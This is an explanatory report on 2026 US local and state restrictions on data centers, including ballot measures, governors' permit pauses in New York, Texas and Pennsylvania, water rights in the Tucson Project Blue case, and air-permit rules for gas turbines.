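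A referendum petition can also delay a project before anyone votes. In Mason, Michigan, residents petitioned against an ordinance regulating data centers because they thought it was too weak. The council repealed it, and the mayor said that waiting for the election would have left it suspended for five months. If a petition suspended a rezoning in the same way, it could delay the developer. But not every decision is open to a referendum. In March, a Missouri judge ruled that voters in Independence could not use one to overturn a tax-incentive ordinance for a data center.

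The run of restrictive results ended on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data center already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Rejecting the bonds would not have revoked the project's right to build. With the two Clarksville bond measures included, 46 of 49 results have been restrictive. Mandan, North Dakota, votes on December 15 on a ban with a 25-megawatt threshold.

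### How many places had a project to stop

In the latest national count, KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (October 7, 2026), nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban. That is a little over 1% of the nearly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships in the United States.

Other trackers give very different figures because they count different things. The National League of Cities found at least 76 local governments that had tried to adopt a moratorium or ban, including some that failed, and Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) called that a likely undercount. The Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cites the news site Heatmap's August tally of more than 530 local laws, which includes laws that restrict data centers without halting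 them, and one county can pass several. The growth is clearer than the exact number, since Chang (2026), in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*, reported more than 300 bans and moratoria from 2023 to June 2026, most of them adopted in 2026.

A count of places with restrictions does not show how many had a large project pending. Boise had no applications for a mega data center when it acted, and Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) described a wider trend of governments adopting restrictions before any developer arrives. The count may also overstate the effect on construction, since most bans are in metropolitan areas while about two-thirds of new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

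The ballot measures more often responded to an actual proposal. Montminy classes nine of the year's first 50 as votes on specific projects, though the four in Wilmington all concerned one development and the two in Clarksville another. That classification misses general rules that residents wrote with one proposal in mind. Mandan's ban responds to a data center planned by Stark Power. In Janesville, Wisconsin, residents proposed requiring a public vote on any project above $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant. The council was then considering an 800-megawatt, $8 billion campus there, according to Ballotpedia. The measure passed, so that campus would now need voters' approval. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, counted 21 Ohio municipalities where residents used the ballot to try to block proposed data centers.

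The research firm SemiAnalysis has checked the moratoria against individual projects. In September, it found that only 1.5 of the roughly 20 gigawatts planned in areas with local restrictions faced delay, according to *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026). By October, it estimated that local restrictions had delayed three projects, which accounted for about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The October estimate excludes Texas's statewide freeze on environmental permits.

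These places did have large projects, but the pauses mostly did not affect them, because most of the exposed capacity already had legal protection or would not need the frozen approval until after the pause was due to end. Projects in the second group will avoid delay only if councils let their moratoria expire, and Edmond and Baltimore County did not. The estimate also covers only projects that SemiAnalysis could identify, so it leaves out developers who never applied because of a moratorium.

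Counting delayed projects may understate the effect of an early moratorium. A council that acts before anyone applies faces no vested rights and probably no lawsuit, and it can have new rules in force by the time the first developer arrives. If it waits until a campus has its permits, voters may be able to decide only how the campus is financed, as opponents in Clarksville found.

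## Statewide pauses in New York, Texas and Pennsylvania

A developer blocked by a moratorium in one county can look for land in another. A statewide pause removes that option, because the same state agencies issue environmental permits in every county. In the summer of 2026, three governors ordered a pause or something close to one: Kathy Hochul in New York on July 14, Greg Abbott in Texas on August 3 and Josh Shapiro in Pennsylvania on August 18.

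Maine's legislature passed a bill, LD 307, that would have created the first statewide pause, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. The three later pauses came from governors rather than legislatures, which made them quick to start but limited what they could cover.

### What a governor can order

The agencies that issue state environmental permits usually answer to the governor, who can tell them how to use their legal discretion. Such an order needs no hearing or vote, so an agency can stop work on a class of applications the same day. But a governor can't amend a statute. If the law sets a deadline for a decision, or entitles applicants who meet fixed standards to a permit, an agency that delays or refuses on the governor's instructions may lose in court. Towns and counties also keep their zoning powers under state law.

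In *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026), Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro directed the Department of Environmental Protection, which is part of his administration, to change how it handles permits. The state's Public Utility Commission is independent, so he could only tell his energy counsel to "advocate for" new rules there. The order applies only as far as existing law permits.

Abbott acted through letters to officials. He sent the August 3 letter to the chair of the Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose members the governor appoints, and to the chief executive of the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), the nonprofit company that runs most of the state's grid under the commission's oversight.

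### New York's Executive Order 62

In May, Hochul told reporters she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium" and did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. Two months later she ordered a moratorium, and then made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. She said the scale of the 30 applications then pending had helped change her mind.

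The order directs the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to leave certain permit applications undecided. It covers wetland, air, water, stormwater and other discretionary approvals for building or expanding a data center that uses or could use at least 50 megawatts, according to *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. That threshold is a sixth of the power of xAI's first Memphis site, so any large AI campus would exceed it. The pause applies to applications that DEC had not found complete as of July 14, and to all later ones.

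A developer can't easily avoid the pause by not mentioning the data center in its application. DEC may require any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data center, and can treat the application as incomplete without an answer (Kosek and Lee, 2026, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*).

The order does not apply to operating data centers or to applications that were already complete. New York law sets deadlines for DEC to decide complete applications, which probably explains the cutoff. Kosek and Lee also read the order as exempting permit renewals for projects under construction, though they advised clients to check with DEC.

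Local approvals continue, so a project that needs no discretionary approval from DEC can go ahead. Few large AI campuses are likely to meet that condition, because their backup generators normally need a state air permit. The order also exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. An AI company might claim the research exemption for a cluster that trains experimental models, but that would be a strained reading of an order aimed at large data centers.

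New York's pause lasts until the state's Department of Public Service finishes a generic environmental impact statement, a study of data centers as a class. Agencies will then use the study when they review individual projects, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Lawyers disagree about the timetable. Kosek and Lee write that the final statement is due within 12 months, but they also call that a target. Davis Wright Tremaine finds no deadline. Both agree that the pause ends with the study rather than on a fixed date. Unlike most local moratoria, it would continue without a new vote if the study ran late.

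The pause was still in force in early December. The Department of Public Service must hold a technical conference on grid connections for large users by December 31 and publish proposals by February 12, 2027, but neither step lifts the pause.

Davis Wright Tremaine lists several grounds on which a developer might sue. A court could find that the governor lacked authority to suspend permit processing, or that the order created new rules without following the formal procedure for making them. Some developers may also claim vested rights, though that claim looks weak for the incomplete applications the order mainly targets.

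### The New York bill

On the morning Hochul acted, some outlets reported the wrong measure. 710 WOR's *NY Governor Hochul To Sign Data Centers Moratorium* (2026), for example, said she was expected to sign a bill. She signed the executive order instead, and the bill is still unsigned.

The bill began in the Senate as S10642, the Responsible Data Center Development Act. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* shows that the Senate replaced it with the Assembly's version, A11560, on June 4. The legislature passed that version the same day, so Hochul can sign or veto only A11560. In New York, the governor's time to decide starts when the legislature delivers a bill, which can happen months after the vote. *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the data center bill was still waiting in September and was one of more than 750 bills passed in the session.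 *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026) reports that supporters rallied for Hochul's signature on December 2, when the bill had not yet reached her desk.

The bill would go further than the order. It would pause state permits for one year for new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It also contains lasting requirements that utilities put large data centers in their own customer class and that the state set energy-efficiency goals for new and existing sites. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* adds that developers of large new sites would have to pay for benefits to the host community, such as home energy upgrades, meet wage and apprenticeship rules, and build with American iron and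 steel.

Hochul could not have imposed most of these duties by executive order, because they create new obligations for private companies. Her office said the bill was complex and needed more work, according to Kosek and Lee. If she signs it soon, its one-year pause could also last longer than the pause she ordered, which she expects to end around July 2027.

### The Texas audit

Far more proposed capacity was waiting in Texas than in New York. ERCOT was considering requests to connect more than 474 gigawatts, over five times its grid's record peak demand, and data centers accounted for about 90% of them, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). New York's queue held nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests in May, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). Companies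 will never build much of the capacity in either queue, because filing a request costs little compared with building a campus, and a developer may file several while it looks for a site.

ERCOT had planned to study requests from users of 75 megawatts or more together, in a process called Batch Zero. By August 7 it was supposed to sort them into projects that earlier studies already covered, projects to study in this batch, and projects that had to wait for a later round. In late July, ERCOT (2026) counted about 205 gigawatts as eligible and excluded 315 projects because they had no qualifying study. More than half of the queue would therefore have missed this round even without Abbott's intervention.

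In his August 3 letter, Abbott told ERCOT and the commission to audit every data center seeking a connection before approving any more. The same day, ERCOT gave notice that it would not issue the August 7 classifications. The letter had not changed the deadlines in ERCOT's own rules, so a week later ERCOT asked the commission for exceptions to them, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026).

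The audit covers each company's public subsidies, power and water use, effects on neighbors, and ownership. A company that doesn't respond or gives materially false information loses its place in Batch Zero. The penalty matters because most Texas data center operators had ignored earlier state requests to report their water use, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. ERCOT also decided to question companies seeking between 25 and 75 megawatts, which added almost 9 gigawatts. By mid-September, it planned to survey more than 400 data centers, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026).

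The delay may be shorter than the governor's announcement suggested. ERCOT had already planned to verify these projects during the Batch Zero study, and the letter mostly required it to do so earlier. ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) kept the original deadline of April 9, 2027, for the study results but warned that the audit might later change it. ERCOT also asked to continue stability checks for the most advanced projects, with six in the August round and up to 17 in November. Gibson Dunn concluded that the directive was not a moratorium, though Beveridge & Diamond called it one.

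Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that operating data centers were unaffected. The August letter covered grid connections, so it also did not affect new campuses that generated all of their own power and needed no connection from ERCOT.

Abbott largely closed that gap on September 21 by extending the pause to environmental permits, according to *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026). He told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing "all permits related to data center projects" while the other agencies gathered information. A campus running on its own gas turbines needs a TCEQ air permit, so it now had to wait too.

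The permit freeze was less complete than Abbott's wording suggested. Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*, reported that the campaign groups Public Citizen and FracTracker had identified 35 permitting actions in the weeks after his directive. They included at least six newly approved stormwater permits, which builders need before they clear and grade a large site. Foxhall (2026), in *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*, reported that TCEQ insisted it was complying, but said a day after the groups published their findings that it had suspended those six permits. TCEQ's interim director had also described the pause to Abbott more narrowly, as covering construction or infrastructure "directly supporting data centers". That wording could leave out a power plant or pipeline that also serves other customers.

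TCEQ was reviewing data center permits again by November 18, two weeks after the election, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The freeze had lasted about eight weeks, or a fifth of TCEQ's target time for a new case-by-case air permit.

There is no sign yet that the grid audit has finished. In August, ERCOT was aiming to complete it by December, according to *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December* (Walton, 2026). Lasting rules will probably need a new law. Thomas Gleeson, the utility commission's chair, told Abbott in July that the commission needed more powers from the legislature to regulate the industry fully, according to the law firm Troutman. The legislature next meets in regular session in January 2027. In *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, Rains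 (2026) calls Abbott the outgoing governor, so a successor may have to decide what to do with the audit's findings.

### Pennsylvania's order

Shapiro first tried to set conditions for data centers through legislation. The state House passed his requirements with votes from both parties, but the Senate would not hold a vote, he said, according to FOX 29's *Gov. Shapiro signs executive order putting guardrails on Pennsylvania data centers*. His executive order uses state permits to press developers to accept the same conditions.

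The order applies to data centers with a peak demand above 25 megawatts. Before the Department of Environmental Protection issues any permit, the developer must show that the project fits the local comprehensive plan and has all local zoning and subdivision approvals. The rest of the process depends on whether the developer signs a binding agreement to follow the governor's requirements on energy costs, transparency, jobs and the environment.

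With a signed agreement, the department reviews applications as they arrive, even while the township is still deciding. Without one, it won't start its review until the developer has all local approvals and any water authorizations, and it won't issue any permit until it has reviewed all of the project's applications. The developer also loses access to two state programs that guarantee timely permit decisions, and to the sales tax exemption for data center equipment. The text of the order leaves developers who don't comply this slower path to state approval, although Columbia Gorge News reported that they would have none.

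Official figures from Virginia and Texas give a rough idea of how much slower the process is without an agreement. A rezoning and site plan take 11 to 14 months, and a case-by-case air permit takes more than nine. A developer with an agreement could complete both at about the same time, while one without would complete them one after the other, which would take 20 to 23 months. Most companies will probably sign, and *Pennsylvania Data Center Order Makes Consent Agreements Key* (Bockis, Dixon and Witmer) gives the agreements the same importance.

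Aton and Marshall (2026), in *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers*, wrote that the plan would effectively halt new development that local officials oppose. Local opposition could already halt projects that needed rezoning. The order adds another obstacle for a developer trying to get state permits while fighting a township. If a court ordered the township to approve the project, as Pennsylvania courts can in exclusionary-zoning cases, the developer would presumably satisfy most of the order's local-approval condition.

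The condition on comprehensive plans is more open to challenge. Under state law, agencies "shall consider and may rely upon" local plans and zoning when they review permits, and Shapiro has made that reliance mandatory. But Pennsylvania generally treats a comprehensive plan as guidance, so a township can approve a project that departs from its plan. The department would then have to withhold permits from a project the township wanted. Reed Smith's *Pennsylvania governor signs executive order imposing new requirements on data center development* raises the question of how the order fits with the state's planning code.

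The order took effect immediately for applications filed after August 18, including new applications from projects already under way. It also removed existing data center projects from the state's fast-track permit program. By then, the department had received applications related to 20 proposed data centers, out of more than 100 reported proposals. Shapiro said only five had the permits they needed to operate, and none of those was running yet. The order stays in force until a governor amends or rescinds it.

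### Speed and reach

| | New York | Texas | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of order | July 14 | August 3, widened September 21 | August 18 |
| What it holds back | Discretionary state environmental permits | New grid connections; for about eight weeks, environmental permits too | State environmental permits, until the project has local approval |
| Size of data center | 50 MW or more | 75 MW or more in Batch Zero; the audit also covers 25–75 MW | Over 25 MW |
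| What it spares | Operating sites, complete applications, local permits | Operating sites; sites that need no grid connection, except during the permit freeze | Applications filed by August 18 |
| How it ends | When the state completes its impact study | When ERCOT completes the audit | When a governor amends or rescinds it |
| Position in early December | In force | Permit reviews resumed; audit due in December | No end date |

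All three orders took effect on the day the governor signed them, while New York's bill still had no legal effect six months after it passed. The governors could act quickly because the orders applied to steps their agencies already controlled, so a project that had completed the relevant step could usually continue.

New York's order affects projects at an early stage. A company with an incomplete permit application may be many months from building, so the pause would have little effect on construction at first and more the longer it lasts. In Texas, a company waiting for a grid connection can keep building its data halls if it has the other approvals, and it may lose no time if the connection is ready by the time the halls are finished. The September permit freeze could stop work sooner, because a company without a stormwater permit could not start clearing its site.

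A statewide pause also leaves companies free to build in another state. For a company that hasn't yet bought land, New York's pause may only be a reason to look elsewhere. Moving is harder for a developer that already has a site, a power contract and local approval.

### Arguments over the pauses

Supporters of statewide pauses argue that data centers affect people well beyond the towns that approve them. Shapiro's order cites the regional electricity market's independent monitor, which estimated that data centers caused $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the costs in the market's last four capacity auctions. Utilities pass much of that on to customers who had no say in any zoning vote. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that backed the New York bill, also objects to the industry's water use and air pollution and argues that working people get little in return.

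Small towns may also need the state's help. Developers have proposed six campuses with 51 buildings in Archbald, a Pennsylvania borough of about 7,500 people. In *What People Are Saying About Governor Shapiro's Executive Order*, from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, the head of the state's association of township supervisors praised Shapiro for respecting local governments. In New York, Hochul wanted to "step back and let the state take control", but her order does not affect local permits.

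The industry's main concern is uncertainty. Kosek and Lee advised companies in New York to check who would pay for a delay under their construction contracts, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned of consequences for project financing. Abbott had once promoted Texas as the "epicenter of AI development", and Warner and Thornton (2026), in *Data Center Industry Responds in Wake of Texas' Dynamic Regulatory Changes*, described the change in policy as dramatic. On costs, the industry can point to a pledge by seven of the largest AI companies to supply or buy their own power and pay for the grid upgrades they need, though Shapiro noted in his order that the pledge is not binding.

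The complaint about uncertainty is weaker for the many proposals that have no customer and may never go ahead. According to Shapiro's order, most proposals in Pennsylvania are of this kind. The Texas audit could even help serious developers if it removes such requests from the queue, because ERCOT could then plan power lines for the data centers that companies are likely to build.

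## Water supply and discharge approvals

A data center has to move heat from its chips into the outside air. In a dry climate, evaporating water is often the cheapest way to do this, and a large site can evaporate hundreds of thousands of gallons a day. An agency or utility can therefore make a design unworkable by refusing the water, but the developer can often change the design, as one did in Tucson, Arizona.

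### Rights, service and discharge

A *water right* lets its holder pump groundwater or divert water from a river. A *service agreement* commits a utility to deliver water from its own supply. A *discharge permit* limits what a company may release into a river or sewer. A company doesn't need a water right if it buys its water from a city, and it may not need a service agreement if it has its own wells.

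Eastern states mostly follow *riparian* law, under which anyone who owns land beside a river may make reasonable use of its water. The right comes with the land, and owners share the loss in a shortage. Many eastern states also require permits for large withdrawals. An agency can refuse a new permit, and because permits usually expire after a set number of years, it can also decline to renew an old one.

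Western states mostly follow *prior appropriation*, which gives the first person who puts water to use a right to a fixed quantity of it. In a shortage, holders of older rights take their full share before holders of newer ones get any. The state can refuse a new right if earlier users have claimed all the water. An existing right is property, so the state generally can't take it back without paying. However, it can cut off newer rights in a drought and cancel rights that have gone unused for years.

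Holders can sell these water rights, often separately from the land, so a latecomer can buy or lease an old right when the state won't grant a new one. Oracle (2026) describes a similar arrangement for Project Jupiter, a data center in New Mexico that buys water under contract from an existing rights holder and will not drill new wells.

A utility usually has to serve customers inside its service area on equal terms, but it has much more freedom to refuse a site outside that area. Some utilities also limit large customers inside it. In September 2025, the Kyl Center for Water Policy at Arizona State University counted ten Arizona water providers with rules to limit demand from new large users.

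A company that releases wastewater into a river needs a federal Clean Water Act permit, which lasts at most five years. To use a city sewer, it needs the utility's consent and often a local permit. Neither permit gives the company a property right, and a utility can act quickly when something goes wrong. Cheyenne, Wyoming, suspended industrial wastewater discharge after a bacterium was found at a Meta data center due to open in 2027, according to *Cheyenne Suspends Industrial Wastewater Discharge Amid Bacterium Discovery at Meta Data Facility* (Walton, 2026).

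### Tucson refuses Project Blue

Project Blue is a data center that the developer Beale Infrastructure is building on 290 acres just outside Tucson. The City of Tucson's *Project Blue* (2025) says the original plan was to cool the site with drinking water for less than two years, then with reclaimed water, which is mostly treated wastewater. Together with a second site, it would have needed about 1,910 acre-feet (about 620 million gallons) a year, or 6% of the city's reclaimed supply.

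Beale offered to pay for an 18-mile pipeline and to replace every gallon of water it used. The draft agreement capped each site's use, charged about $750 per acre-foot to fund replacement water, and let the city shut off service if the company broke the terms. This Is Tucson reported that hundreds of residents doubted the city could enforce these commitments.

Pima County had already rezoned the land and agreed to sell it to Beale, on condition that Tucson annexed it. The city council unanimously rejected annexation on August 6, 2025, as AZ Luminaria's *Tucson City Council rejects Project Blue amid intense community pressure* (2025) reported. The vote came 13 days before a planned public hearing. It also ruled out city water for the site, since annexation was the "only path to water service," according to a city spokesperson quoted in AZ Luminaria's *Project Blue data center pushes ahead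 in Pima County* (2025).

In September, Beale Infrastructure announced a new air-cooled, closed-loop design that recirculates its water instead of evaporating it. Beale apparently lost its intended operator, Amazon Web Services, because of the change. One source told the Arizona Daily Star that Amazon "can't live with air cooling", and the newspaper's sources said Beale was negotiating with Meta instead. According to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025), a Beale executive told state regulators the company was confident of finding a customer before the site opened.

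The project kept its power supply. The Arizona Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, authorized Tucson Electric Power to supply more than 350 megawatts, according to Construction Reporter's *Giant Project Blue Project in Arizona Moving Forward*. In December, Beale and the county renewed their agreement, which now required air cooling and water rights secured through the state.

### How Project Blue got its water

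Arizona's 1980 groundwater law restricts new pumping around Tucson but preserves rights based on earlier uses. Owners can sell some of these *grandfathered rights* separately from the land, and with state approval the buyer can pump from a new well in the same management area. The law firm Gammage & Burnham (2026) explains that Bobcat Tucson Water LLC, a company tied to Beale, used three such rights to get approval for two wells.

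The Arizona Department of Water Resources could refuse only if the rights were invalid or the wells broke its rules, which include a limit on how much a new well may lower the water in neighboring wells. Arizona's requirement to prove a 100-year water supply did not apply, since it covers housing subdivisions.

The permits allow Beale to pump 96.5 acre-feet a year. The company expects to use 15,000 to 20,000 gallons a day, or 17 to 22 acre-feet a year, according to the Arizona Daily Star (2026). The newspaper, citing state documents, dates the approval to January 2026, while Gammage & Burnham gives May.

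If Beale had found no rights to buy, the city's refusal might have helped it get a state groundwater permit. Under the Arizona Legislature's *45-515. General industrial use permits; conditions for issuance; duration of permit*, the state "shall issue" an industrial groundwater permit to an applicant who meets a list of conditions. For a site within three miles of a utility's service area, one condition is that the utility has denied it service. Another is that the applicant shows it can't get other suitable water at a reasonable cost. The permit can last 50 years, and an industrial user doesn't have to replenish the aquifer as a subdivision developer does. This Is Tucson quoted a draft Kyl Center report's warning that an industry refused by a city "may arrive in the region anyway" and pump groundwater.

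Tucson caused more immediate trouble by cutting off city water for construction. Beale's contractor, Ames Construction, had obtained a portable meter from Tucson Water and trucked about two acre-feet to the site. The city revoked the meter on April 24, 2026, and asked Beale to replace the water, according to Tucson Spotlight's *Tucson pulls water access from Project Blue data center* (2026). Beale replied that the city had issued the permit in the normal way.

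Without the meter, Ames had less water to control dust. County inspectors found dust violations on May 8 and 11 and threatened fines of up to $10,000 a day. Ames blamed the loss of the meter, and Beale paused site work while the contractor arranged another source. By May 14, Ames said it had seven water trucks on the site. *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor* (Cree, 2026) reports that a local recycling business also stopped selling water to the construction crews in July after a public backlash.

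None of this stopped the project for long. *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (Kunichoff, 2026) reports that crews have cleared the land and drilled the wells, and that Beale says the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028. The refusal may have delayed Beale only slightly. A city page once said the first phase could be operating as soon as 2027, which suggests a delay of about a year, but the same page gave a schedule for that phase running to 2029.

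The council got a data center that should use far less water, but the city gave up the pipeline, the promised replacement water, the power to shut off service and an estimated $97 million in tax revenue over ten years. The site will also draw on groundwater instead of reclaimed water. The refusal probably still had a good result for residents who objected mainly to the amount of water, but it did not stop the data center, as others had wanted.

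### What closed-loop cooling costs in electricity

A data center with evaporative cooling that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. This Is Tucson cites a trade magazine's figure of about 462,000 gallons of water a day for some very large data centers with evaporative cooling. The figure isn't tied to a particular size of site, but assuming it applies to a 100-megawatt one, the site uses about 0.7 liters per kilowatt-hour. That is well below the 1.8 liters that researchers often use as an industry average, so this example may understate the water use.

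Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, pointed This Is Tucson to a 2022 study of two Phoenix-area data centers, in which the air-cooled one was almost 13% less energy-efficient than the water-cooled one. If that means 13% more electricity for the same computing, the closed-loop version of the example needs 113 megawatts.

The water figure uses the top of each range in Beale's estimates for Project Blue: 20,000 gallons a day for bathrooms, kitchens and similar uses, plus 3 million gallons to fill the loop, replaced every five years.

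| | Evaporative cooling | Closed loop with air cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | 100 MW | 113 MW |
| Electricity per year | 876 GWh | 990 GWh |
| Water per year | 169 million gallons (about 518 acre-feet) | 8 million gallons (about 24 acre-feet) |

The closed loop saves about 161 million gallons of water a year but uses an extra 114 gigawatt-hours of electricity, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours for each gallon saved. At an illustrative price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $8 million a year, which a company spending billions on a campus can afford.

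A limit on power would be a bigger problem. If the utility will supply only 100 megawatts, the company has to run about 12% less computing to leave enough power for air cooling. At Project Blue, the same share would be about 40 of the 350 megawatts. Air cooling also uses the most power on the hottest afternoons, when demand on Arizona's grid is highest, and the power plants that supply the extra electricity may also use water.

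The water saving is less certain than the table suggests. In the Phoenix study, the air-cooled center used water only about 66% more efficiently. If that means it used 66% less, the example would still need 57 million gallons a year. Beale's much lower figure is a forecast for a design it has not finished. The well permits set a firmer limit of about 31 million gallons a year. A 100-megawatt site with evaporative cooling would need more than five times as much, so Beale couldn't go back to evaporative cooling on that scale without finding more water.

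A closed loop also makes discharge approvals easier. Evaporative systems regularly drain off water in which minerals and treatment chemicals have built up, while a closed loop needs draining only every few years.

### Texas's penalties for not reporting water use

In Texas, state officials don't know how much water many data centers use. The Texas Water Development Board, which plans the state's water supply, sends large users a mandatory survey. Fewer than 30% of data centers answered it in 2025 (Martinez and Ford, 2026, *Texas could penalize data centers for not reporting water use*). On September 14, 2026, Governor Abbott directed regulators to penalize data centers that failed to report (Kearney, 2026, *Texas moves to penalize data centers for water violations*). He said that data centers "appear to have committed civil and criminal violations" (WOAI, 2026, *Governor Abbott Directs TWDB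 To Penalize Data Center Reporting Failures*).

The penalties for noncompliance are light, and existing law may give the state limited leverage, according to KETR's *Despite tough talk from Abbott and Paxton* (2026). Under the Texas Water Code, failing to return the survey is a Class C misdemeanor, with a fine of at most $500. The company also becomes ineligible for state permits to use surface water, but a data center that buys its water from a city doesn't need one. Companies that ignore the state's grid audit face a much stronger penalty, losing their place in Batch Zero.

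Full reporting would help the board plan and give a city better information before it agreed to supply a new site, but it would not limit how much water a data center may use.

### xAI's recycled-water plant in Memphis

Memphis agreed to supply water to xAI before the company had built the plant that was supposed to reduce its use of drinking water. xAI's first cluster there draws on the Memphis Sand aquifer, the source of the city's drinking water. *xAI Colossus Memphis*, an unsigned online brief, cites an estimate by the group Protect Our Aquifer of 1.3 million gallons a day, with use projected to rise toward 5 million. The 1.3 million figure is almost three times the daily use in the evaporative example.

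xAI promised an $80 million plant to recycle wastewater for its use and broke ground in August 2025. Musk later said the plant was on hold until the company had finished Colossus 2, its second cluster in the area. The mayor, Paul Young, and the head of the city utility responded with public letters urging xAI to complete it.

In June 2026, Young said the company's president, Michael Nicolls, had committed to resuming construction of the wastewater treatment plant by the first quarter of 2027. *Public Urges Written Confirmation on Wastewater Treatment Facility* (Johnson, 2026) reports that residents wanted that commitment in writing. The company, which Memphis newspapers now call SpaceXAI or SpaceXSI, promised in a September letter to restart in January. City officials confirmed the date on November 20, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s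 wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

The public letters suggest that Memphis had no binding deadline to enforce. Tucson's draft agreement would have given that city more control by tying water service to the company's promises. Memphis could have made the recycling plant a condition of service at the start, when xAI was in a hurry and had no running cluster to protect. If the plant would have replaced all the aquifer water in the estimate, each month of delay uses about 40 million gallons of that water.

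## Air permits for turbines and backup generators

A data center's air permit covers its gas turbines and backup diesel generators, which release exhaust when they run. The computers give off only heat. Sierra Club's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption “Deal” for Data Centers* (2026) counts 10,500 diesel generators at data centers in Northern Virginia, with a combined capacity of nearly 27 gigawatts.

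The exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, fine particles and carbon monoxide. Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone, which can cause asthma attacks. Fine particles raise the risk of heart disease, lung disease and early death, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), filed in the civil rights group's lawsuit over xAI's turbines in Mississippi.

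The Clean Air Act limits pollution from turbines and backup generators in two ways. Federal equipment standards cap what each new turbine or engine may emit, wherever it is. Permits cover the whole site, and a company must get one before building.

### Review before construction

Congress created the permit program, called New Source Review, in 1977. The reviewing agency, usually a state agency, starts with the site's *potential to emit*, which is the most the site could release in a year if everything ran around the clock at full capacity, within any enforceable limits.

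The agency then compares that figure with a legal threshold. Where the air meets national standards, a site is a *major source* if it could emit 250 tons a year of any one regulated pollutant, or 100 tons if it belongs to a listed industry, according to EPA's proposed rule *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* (2026). The list includes large steam power plants, so a campus that uses its turbines' exhaust heat to make more electricity may face the lower threshold. Where the air doesn't meet the standards, the threshold is 100 tons or less.

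A major source in an area with clean air must meet limits based on the *best available control technology*. The permitting agency sets these limits case by case, based on the greatest emissions reduction it considers achievable after weighing energy use, cost and other environmental effects. For gas turbines, the usual technology is selective catalytic reduction, which injects ammonia into the exhaust and uses a catalyst to turn most of the nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

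The applicant must also use a computer model of how the pollution will spread to show that the site won't cause or contribute to a violation of the national air standards. If existing monitors don't provide enough data, the applicant may have to measure the local air for up to a year before applying. In an area that already violates the standards, the applicant must instead match the lowest achievable emission rate and pay for reductions elsewhere to offset its own pollution.

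The agency publishes a draft permit and takes public comments, normally for at least 30 days. It generally has to issue the permit if the application meets the criteria, even if the project is unpopular. In most states, opponents can appeal to a state board or court, and the company can usually build while the appeal is pending. If the EPA issued the permit, or a state issued it on the EPA's behalf, the appeal goes to the EPA's Environmental Appeals Board, and the permit can't take effect until the board rules.

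The Clean Air Act gives the agency one year to decide on a major-source permit, but the year starts only when the application is complete. Jenner & Block's *EPA Proposes New Definition of “Begin Actual Construction” for NSR Permitting* (2026) says the process often takes a year or more. But according to dates in the NAACP brief, Mississippi took 201 days to approve xAI's permanent turbines in Southaven, even though the company revised its application during that time. States set their own deadlines for smaller sources.

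### Fifteen turbines, with and without a catalyst

Suppose a company wants to install 15 gas turbines, each burning 150 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas an hour. Each would generate roughly 15 megawatts, for a total of about 230 megawatts. Without a catalyst, each turbine emits 0.055 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million Btu, or 8.25 pounds an hour. If it ran all 8,760 hours of the year, it would emit 72,270 pounds, or about 36 tons.

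| | Without a catalyst | With a catalyst |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides per million Btu | 0.055 lb | 0.0074 lb |
| One turbine, per hour | 8.25 lb | 1.11 lb |
| One turbine, per year | 36 tons | 4.9 tons |
| Fifteen turbines, per year | 542 tons | 73 tons |
| Most turbines possible below 250 tons | 6 | 51 |

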